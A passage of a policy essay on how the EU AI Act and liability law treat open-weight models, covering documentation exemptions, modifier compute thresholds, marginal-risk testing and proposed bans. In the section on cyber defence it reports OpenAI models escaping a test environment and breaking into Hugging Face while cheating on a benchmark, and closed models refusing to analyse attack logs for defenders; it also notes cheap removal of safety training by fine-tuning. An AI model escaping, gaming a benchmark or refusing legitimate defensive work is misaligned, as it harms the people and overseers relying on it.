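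The tiny percentage is weak evidence of widespread non-compliance. Most repositories on Hugging Face contain small models, minor variants or datasets whose owners have no duties under Article 53, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. The researchers acknowledge that they measured mentions, not compliance. They suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions, but they didn't test this. A model with no licence can't qualify for the exemption, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

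Two other studies that they summarise are more relevant to the hiring firm. One examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that 3.47% described where the data came from. The other compared 100 model cards with the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

The evidence shows that an integrator can't count on developers to volunteer what the law no longer requires, but it doesn't prove that the exemption caused the gaps. Documentation on Hugging Face was poor before the Act applied. Closed providers may also give integrators their documents privately, so public model cards can't show whether customers of closed models are better informed.

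### Article 25(4) and the missing agreement

Article 25(4), which covers written agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, could give the hiring firm another way to get the information. Under the amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the rule's open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so the model's developer would have to agree with the firm on what help it will give.

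This rule is hard to apply to a download. The firm and the developer have never been in contact, and Apache 2.0 lets the firm use the model without requiring the developer to provide any information. On a literal reading, both break the law if they have no agreement, so a developer that ignores the firm's emails could put the firm in breach. The rule is meant to help integrators such as this firm, but it would then discourage them from using open models.

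Schnurr, who wrote shortly before the EU adopted the amendments, proposes a narrower reading. The duty would arise only if the supplier has a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system. Information would then pass along the chain of existing contracts. An integrator that rented the model from a cloud company, for example, would ask that company, which would ask the developer. Suppliers could refuse requests that don't relate to a specific legal duty.

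Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the research series support or input, and large suppliers would benefit from narrow duties. Still, Schnurr's practical argument is sound, because a supplier cannot sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about. The drawback of his reading is that it removes the duty when a developer only uploads weights, and the integrator gets nothing under Article 53 in that situation either.

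He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses. Article 25(2) already allows this for AI systems. If someone turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must normally provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed in that way. Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. If the courts accept a similar one for models, an open developer should put it in the model card rather than the licence, because a licence that bans use in hiring tools could disqualify the model as open source.

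### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Lyon firm could in theory become the provider of a new general-purpose model by fine-tuning the original, and would then have duties for the model as well as for the hiring tool. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

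If the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which the firm would reach only by training on 5 trillion tokens. If it fine-tunes the model on 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

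That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects the number to grow.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full systemic-risk duties.

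The threshold is much lower if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, it falls to a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model would reach that after training on about 80 billion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning is still far below this, but a company that trains the model on 100 billion tokens of Finnish text would be above it. An exempt developer doesn't have to publish the number of training tokens, and without that number the Finnish company may be unable to estimate the original compute and so become a provider. This is one of the few cases where missing documentation directly creates a new duty for someone else.

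#### Dangerous changes below the threshold

Someone who removes the safeguards from an exempt model and uploads the result usually uses far less compute than the one-third compute threshold. The original developer had no duty to assess or reduce the model's risks. Probably no one is responsible for the change under the Act's rules for models.

The position is somewhat better for models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the one-third compute threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in its risk assessment. The provider would be responsible for a careless assessment, but not for what the modifier did. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could also treat a change that used little compute as significant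 because of its effect on risk. Judging changes by their effect on risk would fit the legal test better than judging them by compute, but modifiers would find the result harder to predict.

The gap largely closes once someone builds the modified model into a regulated product. If fine-tuning makes the hiring tool biased, the Lyon firm is responsible as the maker of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a business that bypasses an image generator's safeguards to make child sexual abuse material is itself breaking the law. The gap mainly concerns modified weights that people share without building them into a product.

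### Who pays for harm

The European Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law, which covers who must compensate a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

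The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a university publishes a speech model on those terms, and a company builds it into an alarm for elderly people. If the model fails to recognise a call for help and a user is injured as a result, the user can claim against the company but not, under the Directive, against the university. The law moves this risk downstream on purpose, which is reasonable because the company earns money from the alarm, can insure itself and chose to rely on the model in emergencies.

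The Directive's exclusion should rarely protect the same developers as the AI Act's exemption, because it covers only non-commercial supply, while the exemption matters only to developers that supply their models commercially. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service could therefore be exempt from the Act's documentation duties and still be liable, together with the manufacturer, for a defective component. The company could argue that its supply is not commercial, since the Directive's recitals associate commercial supply with charging a price or collecting personal data, and it may do neither. It could also argue that weights alone are not software. The courts have not settled either point.

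Open licences usually disclaim all liability. This disclaimer can't reduce what an injured person may claim under the Directive, but it can make it harder for the manufacturer to recover its costs from the developer. The manufacturer may also struggle to defend itself if it never saw the developer's test results. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the product is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, but without those results it will have less evidence.

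Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can become its manufacturer, depending on whether the change affects the product's safety. The one-third rule does not apply here. A company that sells a fine-tuned model could therefore be liable for a dangerous change, even if the change cost only a few hundred euros.

The Directive would give little help to a rejected job applicant because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not discrimination as such. The applicant would normally sue the employer under equality law. The employer might then claim against the Lyon firm under their contract. The firm has no comparable contract with the model's developer, so most of the loss would probably stay with the firm or the employer.

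### Choice, control and inspection

One reply is that integrators accept these burdens knowingly. They choose the model, control how their product uses it and can inspect the weights before they sell anything. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* bases its argument about dividing duties on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Most of the responsibility for the hiring tool belongs to the Lyon firm on the criteria of control and benefit, since it decided to rank people with a language model and earns the revenue. The model's developer couldn't have tested the tool because it hadn't been built yet.

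In principle, integrators could reward developers who document their models well by choosing their models, but in the survey by Chae and colleagues, popular models were no better documented than others. This is only indirect evidence about businesses, because downloads also include those by hobbyists and automated systems. It still suggests that demand alone won't produce better documentation.

Inspection works when the harm shows up in the product's behaviour and the integrator has the skill to look for it. A large bank can test a lending tool on millions of past cases. The firm in Lyon can run a smaller version of that test, and is at fault if it doesn't. But inspection works badly when the information is in the developer's records. Nobody can recover a list of training sources from a model's 70 billion weights, and ordinary tests may never reveal a hidden trigger. The developer should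 provide these facts, since it can write them down once, while thousands of integrators would each have to guess.

The AI Office could arrange this without asking developers to sign thousands of agreements. Article 25(4) lets it publish voluntary model terms for contracts, and Schnurr recommends public disclosure for information that isn't sensitive. The Office could accept, as the developer's part of the agreement, a standard public information sheet that identifies the model version, describes the main data sources and filtering, and lists known failures. This would restore much of the documentation that the exemption waives. To limit the burden, the Office could let developers decline if they state clearly that their model is unsuitable for high-risk products. A firm that used such a model anyway would have little reason to complain about missing information.

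## The case for and against lighter duties for open models

A group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights in July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the text. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't ask for an exemption from any particular duty.

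Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a published reply that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants safety testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for weaker ones. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also favours mandatory testing, whatever a model's country of origin. The researcher David Evan Harris went further in a 2023 article for Tech Policy Press, calling open models "unsecured" and demanding "no exemptions" for them.

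Commercial interests explain some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from closed models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, a few days late. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) is unconvinced by Amodei's reply and adds in the headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

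Even Amodei would exempt weaker models, so the main disagreement is about powerful ones.

### Research, competition, privacy and independence

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe the benefits of open release. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer has retired it. Businesses can use open models without sharing confidential data or paying to train their own. Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of chip time to train, which would have cost about $6 million to rent in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues add that much research also needs the training data, and that open models do little to reduce concentration among chip makers.

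One argument for open models is that they give countries without AI hardware more independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of them offer AI chips. A government elsewhere can still download a small model and run it on ordinary servers.

Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. However, closed developers could fix this problem by giving verified defenders wider access.

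The best reply is that these benefits come from publishing a model, so they justify lighter duties only if the full duties would stop or delay publication. Recital 102 of the EU AI Act cites research and economic growth, but the exemption mostly saves a provider from writing two documents. A company that has spent millions on training is unlikely to keep its weights private to avoid writing them, though a university department might. Most downloads are of models with under a billion parameters, which testing rules for frontier models would hardly affect.

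### Volunteers and compliance costs

Many compliance costs are the same for a large company and a group of volunteers, but only the company has revenue to pay them. California spared volunteer Linux projects one of these costs when it revised its age-attestation law. Slater warns, however, that winning such changes takes legal and technical expertise that open projects often lack.

This argument is about size more than openness. A three-person start-up with a closed model has the same difficulty, and Meta doesn't have it whatever it publishes. Volunteers are also unlikely to train a frontier model. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold takes:

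10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 7 million hours

That costs roughly $14 million. But volunteers can strip the safeguards from someone else's frontier model for very little money, so it is safer to exempt volunteers from duties on training than from every duty on modification.

### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of open models often argue that they add little to dangers that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a test of marginal risk, the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. For each kind of misuse, an assessor has to:

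1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. establish how serious the risk is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. judge how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not established an increase in risk, though the dangers they described could still be real. They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators run on a laptop and anyone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person.

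Later evidence supports their finding on images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The cybersecurity finding is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. Since then, GLM 5.3 has turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, and an attacker on South Korea's banks reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Both cases involve more than finding flaws, but an assessor would now have to redo the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They still have it, but their lead is only a matter of months.

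How much biological risk an open model adds depends on whether it is compared with other open models or with closed ones. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Releasing gpt-oss-120b therefore added little to what other open models already offered. But on this test, open models as a group had nearly caught up with a closed model whose users OpenAI could monitor.

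OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged the marginal risk of the release it assessed to be small, but advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases can raise the frontier to a dangerous level in small steps. If each of ten releases is only 3% more capable than the best open model before it, each adds little, but the last is 34% more capable than the starting point (1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.34).

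Closed models are also an imperfect baseline for judging the risks of open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. A regulator comparing an open model with a closed one should therefore account for the ways people can misuse the closed model.

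Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from August 2026, still calls the added risk of open models unclear.

Marginal risk is a good reason to impose lighter duties on a model that is clearly weaker than those already available. On this basis, Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for open models well below the closed frontier, standard evaluation for those level with it, and outside audits for any that surpass it. But marginal risk is a weak argument for exempting all open models, because someone has to test a model to find out which group it belongs to.

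### Irreversible release, and whether defenders keep up

A recall cannot reach most downloaded copies of an open model. Opponents of lighter duties therefore argue that open developers should have to be more certain than closed ones that a model is safe before they release it.

The letter's signatories accept the fact but expect openness to help defenders more than attackers, because more people can find and fix flaws. Amodei doubts that this is generally true. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

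The two sides may both be right, but about different threats. A software company can release a fix within days, while vaccinating a population takes much longer. The fact that an open release can't be undone is therefore a stronger argument for strict testing for biological risks than for cybersecurity risks, and a weak argument for strict testing of a translation model that could do neither kind of harm.

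### Large companies and the incentive to publish

Another objection is that large companies gain most from an exemption meant for small developers. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU exemption may subsidise anti-competitive behaviour, though the savings are modest and models with systemic risk don't qualify. The objection is stronger against the US federal review, which reportedly excludes open models regardless of their capability or their developers' wealth.

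Rules that bind only closed models might also encourage companies to release their models openly. This would add risk only if open release is riskier than closed release at the same level of capability, and companies would do it only if avoiding the duties were worth more than the revenue they lose by giving their weights away. The US review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, so it seems unlikely to change a company's business model, but it could matter to a company that is undecided or in a hurry to release before a rival.

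### A formal model of the choice

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice as a game between two companies. One, the generalist, has built a general-purpose model with performance α<sub>0</sub>. The other, the specialist, can fine-tune it for a particular field and raise its performance to α<sub>1</sub>.

Before they start, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source. This threshold, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The regulator also sets a penalty, p, for models that fall short, which can represent the cost of the duties that open developers escape. The game then has three steps:

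1. The companies bargain over the generalist's share of the revenue, δ.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make its model.
3. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it.

Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to adapt but leaves it with more of the running costs. The generalist saves on those costs and gains reputation, but earns less from selling access. If ε is the reputational gain and c the running cost, both per unit of performance, the generalist is indifferent between closing its model and just meeting the threshold when:

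p = θ × (δ + α<sub>0</sub>/α<sub>1</sub> − ε − c) × α<sub>1</sub>

The generalist opens the model if the penalty is above this threshold, and keeps it closed and pays the penalty if it is below. For example, if the specialist adds nothing (so α<sub>1</sub> equals α<sub>0</sub>), δ and θ are both 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, the threshold is 0.67 times the model's performance. That is about 0.34 for a model with a performance of 0.5, and about 3.4 for one with a performance of 5.

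The main result is that regulation affects weak and strong models differently. For a weak model, a suitable penalty can leave both companies better off, because the generalist opens the model and the specialist then improves it. For a strong model, a stricter threshold can at most transfer gains from the generalist to the specialist. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps the model closed and both companies lose. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

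On this account, an exemption that spares developers from preparing two documents might persuade the developer of a modest model to publish it, but would not persuade a frontier company. This weakens both the concern that the EU exemption creates a perverse incentive and the hope that it will produce better open models.

Qiu and colleagues' game-theoretic model treats more openness and higher performance as generally good, though they acknowledge that a real regulator must consider safety. The game leaves out competition between several generalists and reduces openness to a single number. It doesn't fit a volunteer project with no revenue. They compare their results with the observed tendency of stronger AI models to be more closed, but not with developers' decisions before and after a law. Kimi K3, a near-frontier model with public weights, fits the game only if Moonshot gains a great deal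 from reputation or from something the game omits.

### Six designs compared

The table shows how six possible rules would apply to ten volunteers who publish a small translation model and to a large company that publishes a frontier model under Apache 2.0.

| Basis for lighter duties | Ten volunteers | Large company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Exempt if the licence qualifies | Also exempt, unless the law adds a limit on capability | A licence reveals nothing about danger |
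| Size of developer or model | Exempt | Full duties | Misses small models that are dangerous |
| Non-commercial status | Exempt, but sponsorship may cause doubt | Full duties, unless a separate non-profit publishes the model | Money is a poor guide to risk |
| Knowledge and control | Share what they know and act on reports | Test before release, with no duty to monitor copies | Can reward a developer for not looking |
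| Staged release | No delay if the model is clearly low-risk | Selected testers first, the public later | Delays a danger without removing it |
| Safe harbour for tested models | Little use unless testing is cheap | Strong reason to test | Protects a bad model that passes a weak test |

California's 2026 revision of its age-attestation law exempts anyone who distributes software under an open licence. Legislators also made clear that the law covers complete consumer products, so people who contribute a component do not have to check ages. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

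The exclusion depends only on the licence, so large companies and volunteers can both use it. This does limited harm because Apple and Microsoft, whose systems most people use, still have to collect users' ages. But if a frontier model's developer is exempt from testing, no other company has to test the model instead.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, bases duties on both commercial status and each party's role. It largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and puts full duties on manufacturers. It sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation, typically a software foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report actively exploited flaws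 in software it helps develop. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Only a legal entity can be a steward, so an informal group of volunteers does not qualify.

A similar category could suit a non-profit that maintains open models. It could publish a safety policy, accept reports of problems and warn users without controlling users' copies. But the software rules depend on users installing fixes, which is much less certain for model weights. A steward category without fines would also be too lenient for a company releasing a frontier model.

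Slater prefers duties based on what developers know and control, and these protect volunteers well. But the law would also have to specify what a large company must find out before releasing a model. Otherwise, the easiest way for the company to comply would be to avoid finding out.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only as evidence of its safety improves. Under the EU rules, a model available only to approved testers is not open source, so a developer that takes this cautious approach cannot claim the exemption until the final stage. The Commission could remove this disincentive by promising not to penalise missing paperwork during a short, genuine trial.

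The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a conditional safe harbour. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, laboratories that use this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. A team of ten volunteers would have no use for antitrust protection, but it could build on the released models. A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to approve a model on time.

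The most sensible approach is to exempt models based on their size and measured capability, and to base the remaining duties on what each developer can know and control. Openly licensed models could still be exempt from paperwork that publication makes unnecessary. Volunteers would have almost no duties, but a large company would have to test its frontier model whatever licence it chose.

### Could a government ban open weights?

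Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open models. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend on whether the ban covers publishing weights, using them in business or possessing them.

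A ban on publishing model weights is the easiest to enforce at home, because few companies can train a frontier model and the authorities know who they are. In the United States, it would face a First Amendment challenge, and it would not stop foreign releases. An essay on Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably could not slow China.

A ban on business use would change what large companies do, since they have auditors, contracts and reputations to protect. It would be harder to enforce against a supplier that had renamed a Chinese model and built it into a product. Amodei objects that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out those attacks. A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, adds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite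 retaliation. It compares them with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. These are good arguments against a general ban, but they don't rule out excluding untrusted models from military systems or power grids.

Nobody could effectively ban possession of open models. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Prohibition might also push people towards unsupervised channels, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Suspicion is weak evidence, but a government ban would probably be harder to enforce than a workplace one, because an employer has far more control over its staff than a government has over everyone with a computer.

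The largest models are easier to restrict because a government could order cloud companies on its territory to stop hosting them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, prefers competition to restriction and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That could draw ordinary businesses away from Chinese models, but attackers would still choose whichever model was most useful to them.
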